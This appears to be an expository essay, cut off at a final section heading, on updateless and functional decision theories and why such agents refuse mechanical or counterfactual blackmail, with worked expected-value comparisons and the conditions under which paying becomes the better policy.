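# Updateless decision theories and refusing extortion after the threat is made

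## What it means to refuse a threat already made

Decision theory studies how an agent ought to choose, given what it believes and wants. In the simplest problems the agent faces only chance, as when it decides whether to take an umbrella in case of rain. Harder problems arise when somebody else forecasts the agent's choice and acts on the forecast, because the agent's way of deciding then affects which choices it will face. Extortion is often such a problem, because an extortionist would like to know beforehand who will pay and has little reason to threaten those who won't.

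Updateless decision theories are a response to problems that involve forecasters. Wei Dai proposed the one called updateless decision theory (UDT) in 2009. An updateless agent picks the rule that looked best before it learned anything about its own situation, and follows it regardless of what it has learned since. Defenders of such theories hold that this agent refuses extortion even when the threat has already arrived and refusing now leads to a far worse outcome than paying. Being known in advance as someone who never pays has a clear appeal, but it is much less obvious why that should still count once the threat has come and a small payment would prevent the harm.

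### Extortion, bargains and warnings

Extortion here means a demand backed by a threat of harm that the threatener would not otherwise choose to cause. The threatener makes the demand, and the target must comply or refuse.

The words "would not otherwise choose" separate extortion from a warning. The economist Thomas Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, observed that a man who says he will fight if attacked, or cut his price if a competitor does, merely communicates incentives he already has. By contrast, a driver who threatens to ram a car that will not give way, or a union that threatens a costly strike over a few cents, has no incentive to carry out the threat, either before the event or after it. Ellsberg (1968), in *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, a lecture he first gave in 1959, likewise noted that carrying out a threat usually hurts the threatener, which makes threats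 somewhat implausible. A target that ignores a warning suffers a harm that was coming anyway, while one that ignores extortion suffers a harm that somebody set up in the hope of being paid.

Distinguishing extortion from a bargain is harder. *Factors of extortion scenarios* gives an example in which Alice and Bob have $10,000 each. Alice can press a button that wipes out Bob's whole fortune and costs her $500, and she demands $1,000 not to press it. If Bob pays, he ends up $9,000 better off than if she presses the button, and Alice ends up $1,500 better off, so both gain from the deal, as a buyer and a seller do. The difference shows only when the deal is compared with a "default" in which Alice makes no proposal. A trade leaves both sides better off than the default, while Alice's scheme leaves Bob worse off. The essay suggests that the default might be what a party would have done if it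 were simply maximizing its own utility, but acknowledges that this notion is vague.

Philosophers who write about coercion face the same problem when they choose a "baseline" against which to judge a proposal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* points out that any conditional threat has the logical form of an offer, and that "your money or your life" could come from a robber or from a company selling a drug. Kiener's entry in another encyclopedia, also titled *Coercion*, recounts Robert Nozick's best-known example, in which a slave owner who beats his slave every morning proposes to skip tomorrow's beating if the slave performs some task. This is an offer if the baseline is the usual course of events, but a threat if the baseline is what morality requires. Nozick let the slave's own preference between the baselines decide, and later writers objected to that too. In some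 cases no baseline looks natural. The post *extortion and trade negotiations* describes two people bargaining over water and food who will both die if they fail to agree. It is odd to treat their deaths as the default when neither would ever let that happen.

The definition of a threat adopted here depends on what the threatener would do anyway, so it excludes the slave owner's proposal. That would be a poor result for an account of coercion, but it suits the present question because the slave's readiness to refuse would not have spared him the beating. The argument for refusing applies only when the harm depends on the prospect of payment.

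Legal writers define these terms differently. Berman (2011), in *Blackmail*, defines extortion as a conditional threat to do something impermissible, and blackmail as a wrongful threat to do something permissible, such as telling a wife about her husband's affair. Decision theorists generally use the two words interchangeably. In the sense used here, the mechanical blackmail case below is extortion whether or not the threatened act would be lawful.

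### The mechanical blackmail case

The running example comes from *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017). A blackmailer has information that incriminates both herself and the agent. She has written a program that, once started, sends the agent a letter and will publish the information, at a cost of $1,000,000 to each of them, unless the agent wires her $1,000 within 24 hours. Nothing else can stop publication, and even the blackmailer cannot recall the program. She can perfectly predict whether the agent will pay on receiving the letter. Because she wants the money but does not want to incriminate herself, she starts the program only if she predicts that the agent will pay.

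| What happens | Agent | Blackmailer |
|---|---|---|
| She never starts the program | $0 | $0 |
| She starts it and the agent pays | −$1,000 | +$1,000 |
| She starts it and the agent refuses | −$1,000,000 | −$1,000,000 |

The case is a variant of one in Soares and Fallenstein's *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2014). In the original, someone who has read the source code of an artificial agent that trades on the stock market threatens it with a virus that will crash the market. The virus would cost each side at least $150 million, and the threatener wants $100 million to disarm it. The later version has the same structure, but the demand is only a thousandth of the threatened loss, which makes paying look even more sensible.

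Two details of the case rule out easy justifications for refusing. First, a program carries out the threat. An ordinary threatener whose target refuses has to decide whether to go through with an act that hurts her as well, and the target may reasonably hope that she won't. Schelling described commitment as a way of leaving the other party the "last clear chance" to avert the damage. The program is such a commitment, so the threat can't be a bluff once the letter has arrived. Second, Yudkowsky and Soares use dollars to stand for everything the agent cares about, so the $1,000,000 loss already accounts for any satisfaction the agent would take in defying a blackmailer.

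### Why the agent pays under CDT and under EDT

Causal decision theory (CDT) and evidential decision theory (EDT) are the standard theories of rational choice in this literature. Under both, the agent takes each available act, weights the value of every possible outcome by how probable it would be if the agent performed that act, and chooses the act with the highest total. They differ over what "if the agent performed that act" means. Under EDT the agent conditions on the act, as it would on any other piece of evidence, and so chooses the act that would be the best news about the outcome. Under CDT it imagines reaching in and setting the act by hand: whatever the act causes changes with it, and everything else stays as it was. With V for the value of the outcome and x for what the agent has observed so far, the rules are:

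- EDT: choose the act *a* with the highest E(V | x, *a*).
- CDT: choose the act *a* with the highest E(V | x, do(*a*)), where "do" marks the setting by hand.

EDT and CDT recommend different choices in Newcomb's problem. A transparent box holds $1,000. An opaque box holds $1,000,000 if a predictor, who is right 99% of the time, predicted that the agent would take only the opaque box; otherwise it is empty. Under EDT, taking only the opaque box is worth $990,000 in expectation and taking both is worth $11,000, so the agent takes only the opaque box. Under CDT, the agent takes both boxes because its choice can't change what is already in the opaque box, and taking both yields an extra $1,000 either way.

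One might expect theories that disagree about predictors to disagree about a blackmailer who predicts. They don't, because in both rules the agent's observations enter before it compares its acts. The agent has seen the letter. It knows, therefore, that the program is running:

- E(V | letter, pay) = −$1,000
- E(V | letter, refuse) = −$1,000,000

The CDT figures are the same. In Newcomb's problem, the agent doesn't know what is in the opaque box, so its act can still be evidence about the contents. Here the agent has already learned from the letter what the blackmailer predicted and what she did about it, so its act gives no further evidence about either. (If she is infallible, a refusal after the letter has probability zero and the EDT figure for it is undefined, but even a small chance of error makes it defined.) So the agent pays, and the blackmailer, who can follow this reasoning, knows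 that it is safe to start the program.

Yudkowsky and Soares discuss another letter, called XOR blackmail, that is easy to confuse with this one. An honest predictor learns whether a house has termites, and sends the owner a letter asking for $1,000 only if the house is sound and the owner will pay, or it is infested and the owner will not. An owner who follows EDT pays because paying would prove the house is sound, while one who follows CDT refuses because paying does not remove termites. But the sender makes no threat, and the letter does not affect whether the house has termites. Mechanical blackmail is harder for CDT because paying does prevent the damage.

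### The same agent before the letter

Suppose the agent hears of the blackmailer a day before she makes her prediction, and somebody offers to sell it a binding commitment to refuse. Without the commitment, the agent can foresee that she will predict payment and send the letter, and that it will lose $1,000. With the commitment, she will predict refusal and leave the program alone, and the agent will lose nothing. The commitment is therefore worth up to $1,000, or up to *q* × $1,000 if the agent thinks there is only a probability *q* that such a blackmailer exists. Yudkowsky and Soares note that CDT and EDT agents would both pay for it. Soares and Fallenstein make a similar observation about their own case, where CDT recommends paying once the virus is out but also recommends building agents that would refuse to pay.

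On Monday the agent wants to be one that refuses blackmail, but on Tuesday it pays, even though its preferences haven't changed and it has understood the blackmailer accurately throughout.

Before the agent knows whether anyone will threaten it (*ex ante*), a policy of firm refusal would make the loss of $1,000,000 unlikely. But once a threat has reached the agent (*ex post*), refusing causes that loss.

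An *act* is a single thing done on a single occasion, here wiring the money or keeping it. A *policy* assigns an act to every observation the agent might make. The agent in the example can observe a letter or no letter, and the policies worth considering are "pay if a letter comes, otherwise do nothing" and "do nothing in either case". An agent choosing between acts compares paying and refusing with the program already running. An agent choosing between policies also considers whether the program is started at all, since the blackmailer starts it only against an agent with the paying policy. The two choices can look the same once the letter has arrived, because both end in a payment or a refusal.

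The *prior* is the set of probabilities the agent holds before the observations in question. In this example, the prior probability of a letter depends on the agent's policy. Given that the blackmailer exists, it is close to one if the policy is to pay and close to zero if the policy is to refuse. To *update* on the letter is to replace that probability with certainty. An *updateful* agent updates before comparing its options, so it weighs $1,000 against $1,000,000. An *updateless* agent doesn't doubt that the letter is real, but it compares policies by the prior and uses the letter only to look up which act the best policy assigns to it.

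Soares and Fallenstein argue that choosing by policy can only help. In most situations the best policy is the one an updateful agent would follow anyway. Where they differ, the policy chooser does better, since it could always have picked the policy of acting like an updateful agent. This is right if "better" means better by the prior. The dispute is over whether an agent that has already received the letter should still judge its options by the prior.

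### Reputation set aside

A familiar reason for refusing to pay, which requires no new theory, is that paying invites further demands from the same threatener or from others who hear of it. *Factors of extortion scenarios* mentions the United States' public policy of never giving in to terrorists' ransom demands, and notes that meeting a $10,000 demand may really cost far more than $10,000. Schelling added that reputation can matter even without an outside audience, because when the same two parties will deal with each other again, each can stand firm now to protect its standing with the other.

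Deterring later demands is an ordinary causal effect of refusing, so an agent can count it under CDT or EDT. In the mechanical blackmail case, refusing costs $999,000 more than paying, so it would save money overall if it prevented more than 999 later demands of the same size. An agent in that position would refuse under any of the theories, so the example would no longer distinguish them. A single threat does distinguish them if the parties never meet again and nobody else learns what the agent did. The blackmailer still forecasts the agent's response, but she does so before the agent acts. Refusing after the letter arrives can affect the agent's later reputation, but it cannot cause her to have made a different forecast.

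Schelling argued that the time to show obstinacy is before the threatener commits herself, and that disbelief does no good once a messenger arrives with a threat she can no longer withdraw. On his account, a stubborn character helps the target only before the threatener commits.

Yudkowsky and Soares hold that an agent following their functional decision theory (FDT) refuses even after receiving the blackmail letter, because it asks which output of its decision function would have the best results. An infallible blackmailer never writes to such an agent, so the agent loses nothing by being disposed to refuse. But they extend the claim to a blackmailer who occasionally errs, and in that case the agent sometimes receives the letter, refuses, and loses $1,000,000. The claim to be tested is therefore that an updateless agent refuses after the threat is made, even though it bears the full loss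 and has no commitment device, because it evaluates policies rather than the acts still open to it.

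## How an updateless agent reasons with the threat in hand

The letter has arrived, the program is running, and the agent has a day to wire $1,000. An updateless agent accepts all of this as fact, just as an updateful agent does, but it maximizes a different quantity.

### The two rules

As before, *x* is what the agent has observed, *a* is an act available to it, and V is the value of the outcome. P is the prior, and E(V | …) is the expected value of V under P, given whatever stands after the bar. A policy π assigns the act π(*x*) to the observation *x*. The rules are:

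- Updateful: having observed *x*, choose the act *a* with the highest E(V | *x*, *a*).
- Updateless: find the policy π* with the highest E(V | π); having observed *x*, do π*(*x*).

A causal theorist would put *a* and π inside the "do" operator, but still only the updateful rule would condition on *x*.

In mechanical blackmail, the agent either receives a letter or doesn't, and either wires $1,000 or keeps it. A policy picks an act for each of the two observations, so there are four policies. Suppose the blackmailer certainly exists and never errs.

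| If a letter comes | If none comes | What the blackmailer does | Value to the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wire | Keep | Starts the program | −$1,000 |
| Keep | Keep | Nothing | $0 |
| Wire | Wire | Starts the program | −$1,000 |
| Keep | Wire | Nothing | −$1,000 |

The updateful agent considers only the possibilities in which a letter came, so it wires the money. The updateless agent works out what the blackmailer would forecast under each policy and what would happen as a result. It finds that the best policy is to keep the money whether or not a letter comes, with a payoff of $0. It follows that policy when the letter arrives and keeps the money.

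The $1,000,000 loss is not in the table because no policy leads to it when the blackmailer predicts perfectly. An agent that would refuse never gets a letter, so its answer matters only through its effect on her prediction. Soares and Fallenstein remark that such an agent acts, in a sense, as if it could not tell whether it is seeing the real threat or is merely part of the blackmailer's prediction. If she can err, a refusing agent will sometimes get a real letter, and the sum then includes the large loss, weighted by the chance of error.

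The table also depends on what she forecasts. She predicts what the agent *would* do on receiving a letter, which is a fact about its policy. Suppose she instead predicted whether the money would arrive, and started the program if she expected it to. An agent that pays when it gets a letter would then make either forecast come true, because it would get a letter and pay only if she forecast payment. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, recommend treating accurate predictions as dependent on the agent's decision rule and not on its decision. Otherwise, they point out, an agent that sees a prediction about itself could deliberately falsify it, and the supposedly accurate predictor would be wrong every time.

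### Why comparing policies is not enough

Updateless agents refuse mainly because they compare policies without conditioning on the blackmailer's letter. The common explanation, that they choose policies where other agents choose acts, is incomplete. Suppose an agent reads the letter, conditions on it, and only then compares policies. (Suppose also that the blackmailer has a tiny chance of error, so that every figure is defined.) Every possibility the agent still considers contains a letter, and across those possibilities the policy of paying is worth −$1,000 and the policy of refusing is worth −$1,000,000. The agent therefore pays, even though it is choosing between policies.

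MacDermott and colleagues make the general point with a version of Newcomb's problem in which the boxes are transparent, so the agent sees the money before it chooses. Selecting a policy while still conditioning on that observation does not have the desired effect, and they find it hard to construct a reasonable problem in which it differs from selecting an act. They therefore prefer the name "updatelessness" to "policy selection".

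The arithmetic shows what the conditioning agent loses. The value of a policy by the prior splits into two parts:

E(V | π) = P(letter | π) × E(V | letter, π) + P(no letter | π) × E(V | no letter, π)

An agent that conditions on the letter compares policies only by E(V | letter, π). It ignores P(letter | π), so it misses the entire advantage of refusing, which is that this probability is close to zero for a policy of refusing and close to one for a policy of paying.

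A CDT agent that disregards the letter but still chooses between acts may pay. Let *p* be the probability it assigned beforehand to receiving a letter. Wiring the money costs $1,000 for certain, and keeping it costs $1,000,000 × *p* in expectation. Because the letter comes before the act, the act cannot change *p*, and the agent pays whenever *p* exceeds one in a thousand. An agent that expects to pay also has good reason to expect a letter. MacDermott and colleagues conclude that to act as it would have precommitted to, an agent must both disregard the letter and choose policies instead of acts. Using the unconditioned prior leads the agent to refuse, provided it evaluates something on which the forecast depends.

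This distinction matters for agents that people might build. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) describes a learning agent that compares whole policies, lets the environment depend on the policy as Newcomb's problem requires, and ranks policies by their expected value in the worst environment it considers possible. The agent also updates its beliefs after each observation, so whether it would refuse a blackmailer's demand after receiving the letter also depends on how much information the update preserves about the case where no letter came.

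The same arithmetic explains why the two rules usually agree. If the chance of each observation is the same under every policy, and what follows an observation depends only on the agent's act there, the agent can maximize each term in the sum separately. The best policy then consists of exactly the acts an updateful agent would choose. Both kinds of agent, for example, take an umbrella when they see dark clouds. Wei Dai gave a more careful example in the post that introduced the theory, *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009). An agent must state the probability that each ball drawn from an urn of five red and five white will be red, and it earns a score for accuracy. The policy with the best average score is to report the proportion of red balls among those left, as Bayesian updating recommends. Blackmail is different because the agent's policy changes the chance of receiving a threat.

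### How the agent reasons under FDT

Yudkowsky and Soares get to refusal by a slightly different route. Their agent has a prior P and a graph G, which records how the variables in its model of the world depend on one another. One of those variables stands for the output of the agent's own decision function when it receives the observation *x*. Call it F(*x*). The causal and functional rules are then:

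- CDT: choose the act *a* with the highest E(V | *x*, do(act = *a*)).
- FDT: choose the act *a* with the highest E(V | do(F(*x*) = *a*)).

A CDT agent imagines setting what its body does, whereas an FDT agent imagines setting what its decision function returns for this input, along with everything else that depends on the function. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026), which defends CDT, fairly summarizes the rival view: the agent chooses what its decision function should output, bearing in mind that the same function may be in use "elsewhere and elsewhen". FDT also uses the observation to pick out which variable the agent sets, rather than conditioning the expectation on it.

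Yudkowsky and Soares call the relation between a function and the things that vary with it *subjunctive dependence*. Two physical systems that compute the same function both subjunctively depend on it. In their example, two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe each add 6288 and 1048. Anyone who sees 7336 on one display can be fairly sure the other shows it too, though neither calculator affects the other. Causal dependence is a special case. If a calculator in Paris had shown a different result, a scribe copying from it would have written a different result. Correlation alone is not subjunctive dependence. If the Paris calculator and one in Tokyo both happen to be pink, buying a green one for Paris would not have changed the colour of the one in Tokyo.

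The blackmailer's model of the agent is like a second calculator. To forecast the agent's response, she has to work out accurately enough what the agent's decision function, F, returns for the input "letter". F(letter) therefore determines her forecast and, if she starts the program, what the agent does. A second variable, F(no letter), determines what the agent does if she doesn't start it.

With the letter in hand, the agent compares two hypotheticals:

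1. It sets F(letter) to "pay". The forecast becomes payment, the blackmailer starts the program, the letter comes, and the agent pays. It loses $1,000.
2. It sets F(letter) to "refuse". The forecast becomes refusal and the program never starts. F(no letter) governs the act instead, and the agent loses nothing.

Even while holding the letter, the agent calculates that its chance of having been blackmailed is about one if it pays and about zero if it refuses, so it refuses.

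Yudkowsky and Soares deny that the agent believes its refusal causes anything in the past. The agent thinks only that if it imagines its decision function returning a different answer, it should imagine a good forecast of that answer changing too. Similarly, if two calculators are doing the same sum, it would be a mistake to imagine only one of them giving a different answer.

In XOR blackmail, the case of the termite letter, the letter is correlated with an infestation, but under FDT changing the output for "letter" changes only whether the letter comes, not whether there are termites. If *t* is the chance of an infestation that would cost $1,000,000, a policy of refusing loses $1,000,000 × *t* in expectation. A policy of paying loses the same amount plus $1,000 × (1 − *t*), since a payer gets the letter whenever the house is sound. The agent therefore refuses here too, but only to save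 the fee, whereas refusing the mechanical blackmailer prevents the threatened harm.

Yudkowsky and Soares answer the obvious objection that the agent ignores evidence by not updating on the fact that it has been blackmailed. They reply that the agent does respond to the letter, by changing where in its graph it intervenes. Without a letter, it would have set F(no letter) and might have acted quite differently. They add that hypotheticals are tools for evaluating acts and are not themselves beliefs, so the agent can imagine a world in which nobody blackmailed it while knowing that somebody has.

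This answers the charge that the letter makes no difference to the agent. But a critic can grant that the letter selects the variable and still object that the agent gives weight to events it knows did not happen. The reply describes how the agent uses its observation but leaves open whether that use is right.

In this formulation the agent sets a single output and doesn't compare complete policies. Yudkowsky and Soares say in a note that they prefer the version with policies but left it out for simplicity, because as far as they can tell the difference matters only in dilemmas with several agents. Both versions lead to refusal in mechanical blackmail.

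### Counterfactual blackmail and the argument for choosing by policy

Soares and Fallenstein's earlier stock-market case, *counterfactual blackmail*, has less lopsided stakes. The demand is $100 million, and the virus would cost each side at least $150 million. The researcher who wrote the virus predicts the agent perfectly and is so risk-averse that he deploys it only when he is quite sure the agent will pay. The agent then has 24 hours to wire the money.

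After deployment, paying saves the agent $50 million, while a policy of refusing, judged beforehand, saves it $100 million. In mechanical blackmail, paying saves $999,000 and a policy of refusing saves only $1,000, so the benefit of refusing looks small by comparison. The updateless calculation still favors refusing in both cases, because against a perfect forecaster a policy of refusing loses nothing and a policy of paying loses the amount demanded, however large the threatened harm.

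Soares and Fallenstein use the case to contrast two ways of thinking. People who ask what the agent *should* do on seeing the virus tend to notice that their answer settles whether anyone will deploy it, and so they say it should refuse. An agent that follows CDT starts from the deployed virus, regrets it, and pays. This contrast underlies their argument that choosing by policy can only help. If π_u is the policy that an updateful agent in effect follows, the argument comes down to an inequality:

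max E(V | π) ≥ E(V | π_u)

Besides measuring value by the prior, the inequality assumes that a policy's value doesn't depend on how the agent arrived at it. The argument would fail if, for example, someone paid people for updating on their evidence. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore limit their own claims to "fair" problems, in which the outcome depends only on how the agent behaves in the dilemma at hand, and they admit that they can't yet define fairness formally.

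One can also compare whole theories instead of policies. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, does this by imagining an intervention, such as education, that makes a whole population follow a given theory. His preferred theory, which tells agents to maximize a subjective model of their own counterfactual utility, is optimal by this measure under certain assumptions. For blackmail, the comparison would have to count both the threats a theory attracts and the losses after a threat is made, because a blackmailer who forecasts responds to the agent's way of deciding before the agent acts.

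The inequality also ignores limits on computation. If an agent receives twenty yes-or-no observations and must then choose between two acts, there are 1,048,576 possible sequences of observations and two to the power of 1,048,576 policies. A real agent can't list them all, and one that searches badly may do worse than one that responds to what it sees.

### What UDT adds to policy selection

The idea of choosing by policy is older than UDT. Soares and Fallenstein trace it to David Gauthier's 1994 article "Assure and Threaten", and name a proposal by Christopher Meacham as similar to Dai's. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne had argued that when standard decision theory leads agents who cannot bind themselves into disaster, this doesn't count against the theory if agents who can bind themselves would escape. In *Binding and Its Consequences*, Meacham (2009) argued that this defence has surprising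 implications for other debates and suggested rejecting it.

On the online forum LessWrong, according to the *Timeline of decision theory*, Vladimir Nesov introduced the problem of counterfactual mugging in March 2009, and Dai's post followed on 13 August. The post did not use the name "updateless decision theory", and its agent did not choose a policy. Dai imagined a decision algorithm S that receives an input X, containing all its memories and sensory data, and has to return an output. The algorithm treats the world as a program that may call S in several places, or call something logically equivalent to S. It chooses the output for X that would make the whole program run best. Mechanical blackmail, written in the style of Dai's own examples, would look like this:

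```
if predict(S, "letter") == "pay":
    if S("letter") == "pay":
        balance = balance - 1000
    else:
        balance = balance - 1000000
```

If S returns "refuse" for the input "letter", an accurate `predict` also returns "refuse", so the lines that take money never run. The algorithm never deletes the possibilities that conflict with its input. Dai noted that it does no explicit Bayesian updating.

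McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, set out this version, now known as UDT1, and its successor as formulas. Write *h* for a possible history of the world, U(*h*) for its utility, and M for the algorithm's "mathematical intuition", which supplies the probability of each history on the supposition that the algorithm behaves in a given way. Then:

- UDT1: on receiving X, return the output Y with the highest Σ M(X, Y, *h*) U(*h*), summing over histories *h*.
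- UDT1.1: find the mapping *f* from inputs to outputs with the highest Σ M(*f*, *h*) U(*h*), then return *f*(X).

Only UDT1.1, which Dai proposed in February 2010, matches the usual description of an updateless agent as one that picks a whole policy. Dai had assumed that choosing each output well would produce the best policy, but then found an apparent counterexample. Suppose two copies of an agent are told that they are number 1 and number 2, and they win a prize only if they press different buttons. Each could reason correctly about its own input and still press the same button as the other. Choosing a policy that assigns a different button to each number solves the problem. Refusing mechanical blackmail requires no such coordination, so UDT1 already refuses.

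UDT combines policy selection with a separate idea, treating the agent as an algorithm. Soares and Fallenstein credit Yudkowsky, who published his "timeless decision theory" in 2010, and the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn with independently discovering the algorithmic idea. FDT, published in 2017, describes it in terms of subjunctive dependence. The idea's best-known use is in the twin prisoner's dilemma, where two agents with identical source code each choose whether to cooperate. Each gains by defecting whatever the other does, but both prefer joint cooperation to joint defection. An agent that thinks of itself as choosing the output of the shared code cooperates, because its twin will do the same.

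MacDermott and colleagues separate the two ideas by classifying theories according to whether the agent conditions on its observations and whether it evaluates its options by evidence, by physical causation, or by "logical causation", in which changing an algorithm changes every instance of it. The table gives their results for the twin prisoner's dilemma. Their results for transparent Newcomb carry over to blackmail, because in both cases someone predicts how the agent will respond to an observation and acts on that prediction, and the agent then sees what that person did.

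| Theory | Mechanical blackmail, letter received | Twin prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| EDT | Pays | Cooperates |
| CDT | Pays | Defects |
| Updateful FDT | Pays | Cooperates |
| Updateless EDT | Refuses | Cooperates |
| Updateless CDT | Refuses | Defects |
| FDT | Refuses | Cooperates |

In the blackmail column, the result depends only on whether the agent updates. An agent could accept everything Yudkowsky and Soares say about algorithms and calculators and still pay because it conditions on the letter. An agent that rejects their account and holds that only physical causes matter could refuse, provided it evaluates policies by the prior and its policy causally affects the blackmailer's forecast. Without that causal effect, the agent needs the algorithmic idea to refuse. Soares and Fallenstein find, for instance, that updateless CDT still pays a blackmailer who works from a copy of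 the agent's original code.

### The missing theory of logical counterfactuals

FDT and UDT both require the agent to consider what would happen if its algorithm returned a different output. But what an algorithm returns for a given input is a matter of logic. If F(letter) is in fact "refuse", then supposing it to be "pay" is like supposing that 6288 and 1048 make 7337. Philosophers call a conditional that starts from an impossibility a *counterpossible*. On David Lewis's account of counterfactuals, all counterpossibles are trivially true. "If F(letter) were 'pay', I would lose $1,000" and "If F(letter) were 'pay', I would gain a million" would both be true, so an agent couldn't use them to choose.

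Logicians are still developing systems for these conditionals, such as *Stratified Counterpossible Logic* (2026), but a decision theory also needs probabilities. In *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018), the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz observed that FDT still needs a rule for assigning probabilities under an impossible supposition.

Yudkowsky and Soares concede that this is the main drawback of FDT relative to CDT, though they regard it as a technical difficulty. Mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if some unproved conjecture were false, even though either the conjecture or its negation is probably a contradiction. An FDT agent's task is also narrower, since it needs to know only how particular forecasts would differ if its own output did. They considered having the agent imagine that it used a *different* decision function, but this doesn't avoid the impossibility,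 because the blackmailer forecasts the function the agent really has. The agent would still have to imagine her forecasting as though that function behaved otherwise. They also argue that CDT is no better off in a deterministic world, where an agent weighing two acts imagines at least one it could not have performed.

Soares and Fallenstein describe two attempts to make logical counterfactuals precise. One adds logical connections to the causal graph, so that setting the node for the agent's algorithm changes everything that depends on it. But nobody knows how to build such a graph from a detailed description of the physical world. The agent would have to recognize its own algorithm even when it is disguised or written in another programming language, and deal with parties who only approximate it.

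The other attempt replaces the graph with a search for proofs. The agent goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst. For each one, it looks for a policy for which ordinary arithmetic can prove "if the algorithm selects this policy, this outcome follows", and it adopts the first such policy it finds. In a variant of the blackmail case, the outcomes in millions of dollars are 0, −100 and −150. The agent starts with 0 and finds a proof that refusing leads to it, because the blackmailer's copy of the algorithm would also refuse. No such proof exists for paying, since an agent that pays gets blackmailed. The agent therefore refuses without considering the other outcomes.

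This procedure needs an unlimited ability to determine whether proofs exist, and it fails where outcomes are uncertain. It can also give wrong answers when a supposition is false. Suppose someone uses it to find the best policy for a trivial program that always returns "low". One can prove that the program does not return "medium", and because anything follows from a false premise, one can also prove that returning "medium" would lead to the best outcome. Soares and Fallenstein explain that the procedure avoids this error when it evaluates its own choices, but they doubt that logical implication is the right way to understand "what would happen if".

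*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) makes some progress on agents whose decisions are related. It studies learning agents that are part of the world they predict. Game theorists ordinarily evaluate a change in one player's behaviour by holding the other players' policies fixed. This framework instead encodes the possible functional relations between the agents and their environment. An agent considering an act it would never perform then infers that it is in a different universe from the actual one, and evaluates the act on that assumption. Under the resulting definition, mutual cooperation in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma is an equilibrium. Once the relations have been specified, the framework gives a precise meaning to some of the counterfactuals FDT requires.

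An FDT agent also has to find the relations. Causal effects can in principle be learned by experiment, by assigning acts at random and recording what follows. MacDermott and colleagues point out that no comparable procedure exists for logical effects, so nobody can yet say, even in principle, how an FDT agent would learn what it needs to know. They suggest that updateless EDT is probably an adequate substitute, since it requires only the statistical association between policies and outcomes.

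An agent that receives a real demand has to judge how far the sender's decision to threaten it depended on what the agent would do. This problem hardly arises in mechanical blackmail, where the blackmailer by stipulation forecasts perfectly and acts on her forecast.

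## When the same reasoning says to pay

In the original mechanical blackmail case, a policy of refusing leads to no losses, because a perfect forecaster never sends a letter to an agent that would refuse. Other threateners make mistakes or don't forecast at all, so an agent that refuses will receive some threats and suffer the full harm each time. An updateless agent has to count those losses when it compares policies, and sometimes they make paying the better policy.

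### The condition for refusing

Let D be the demand and L the loss that follows a refusal. Let *s* be the prior probability that an agent receives a threat if its policy is to pay, and *r* the probability if its policy is to refuse. Suppose, as in mechanical blackmail, that paying always prevents the harm and refusing always leads to it. A payer then expects to lose *s* × D and a refuser expects to lose *r* × L, so an updateless agent refuses only if:

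*r* × L < *s* × D

Equivalently, refusing is the better policy only if *r*/*s* is smaller than D/L. In mechanical blackmail the demand is a thousandth of the loss, so refusers would have to receive threats less than a thousandth as often as payers do.

An updateful agent that has been threatened compares L with D. When *r* equals *s*, the two probabilities cancel, so an updateless agent also pays any demand smaller than the harm. Updatelessness therefore leads to refusal only when threateners respond strongly enough to the target's policy.

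Yudkowsky and Soares work through a case with an imperfect blackmailer. She threatens every payer, but with probability 0.09% she also wrongly predicts that a refuser will pay. A policy of paying costs $1,000, while a policy of refusing costs 0.0009 × $1,000,000, or $900, in expectation. The agent therefore refuses, even though it knows after receiving the letter that the blackmailer has made a mistake. They then say that the agent pays if the chance of error is 0.011%, which must be a misprint for 0.11%. At 0.011%, refusing would cost only $110 in expectation, even less than before, while at 0.11% it would cost $1,100, more than paying.

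The agent switches from refusing to paying when the blackmailer mistakenly threatens more than 0.1% of refusers. A blackmailer who knows this has a reason to make her forecasts slightly less accurate, or to commit in advance to ignoring them.

Refusing is much easier to justify in counterfactual blackmail, the stock-market case from Soares and Fallenstein. The demand is $100 million and the loss is $150 million, so D/L is two thirds. If the researcher threatens every payer, refusing remains the better policy until he also threatens two in every three refusers, which would require very poor forecasting. A much lower error rate would make refusing the worse policy in the mechanical version, where the demand is smaller, because a refuser gains little by deterring threats and loses a great deal from the few it fails to deter.

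Both thresholds apply only if every payer receives a threat. A blackmailer who is afraid of incriminating herself might pass over many agents that would have paid. If she threatens only half of them, a policy of paying costs $500 in expectation, and refusing is better only if her error rate with refusers is below 0.05%. If she instead threatens refusers and passes over payers with the same probability *e*, refusing is better only if *e* × L < (1 − *e*) × D, which means *e* must be below D/(D + L). This threshold is still about 0.1% for mechanical blackmail, but for counterfactual blackmail it falls from two thirds to 40%.

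The probability that a blackmailer exists does not affect the choice. If that probability is one in a million, *r* and *s* both shrink by the same factor, so their ratio does not change.

### Threateners who don't forecast

An indiscriminate threatener sends the letter whether or not she expects the target to pay. She may be unable to forecast, or may not bother. Suppose that 1% of blackmailers are like this and that the other 99% threaten every payer and err with 0.09% of refusers. A refuser's chance of receiving a threat is then:

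*r* = 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.0009 ≈ 0.0109

A policy of refusing costs about $10,900 in expectation and a policy of paying still costs $1,000, so the updateless agent should pay. If it can't tell the good forecasters' letters from the others, it should pay them too, although it would have refused if they were the only blackmailers.

Very few indiscriminate threateners are enough to make paying the better policy. The forecasters' errors already account for $900 of the $1,000 that a refuser can afford to lose, so refusing remains better only if fewer than about one blackmailer in 10,000 is indiscriminate. Even if the forecasters never erred, the limit would be one in 1,000. With the stakes of counterfactual blackmail, the same 1% would hardly matter, because a refuser would expect to lose about $1.6 million and a payer $100 million.

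Anyone who recommends refusing mechanical blackmail in practice needs to be confident that more than 999 blackmailers in 1,000 would have left a refuser alone. It is hard to see what would justify that confidence. The thought experiment stipulates that blackmailers behave this way, but people who apply its conclusion to real extortion often omit that assumption.

### Whether refusal drives them out

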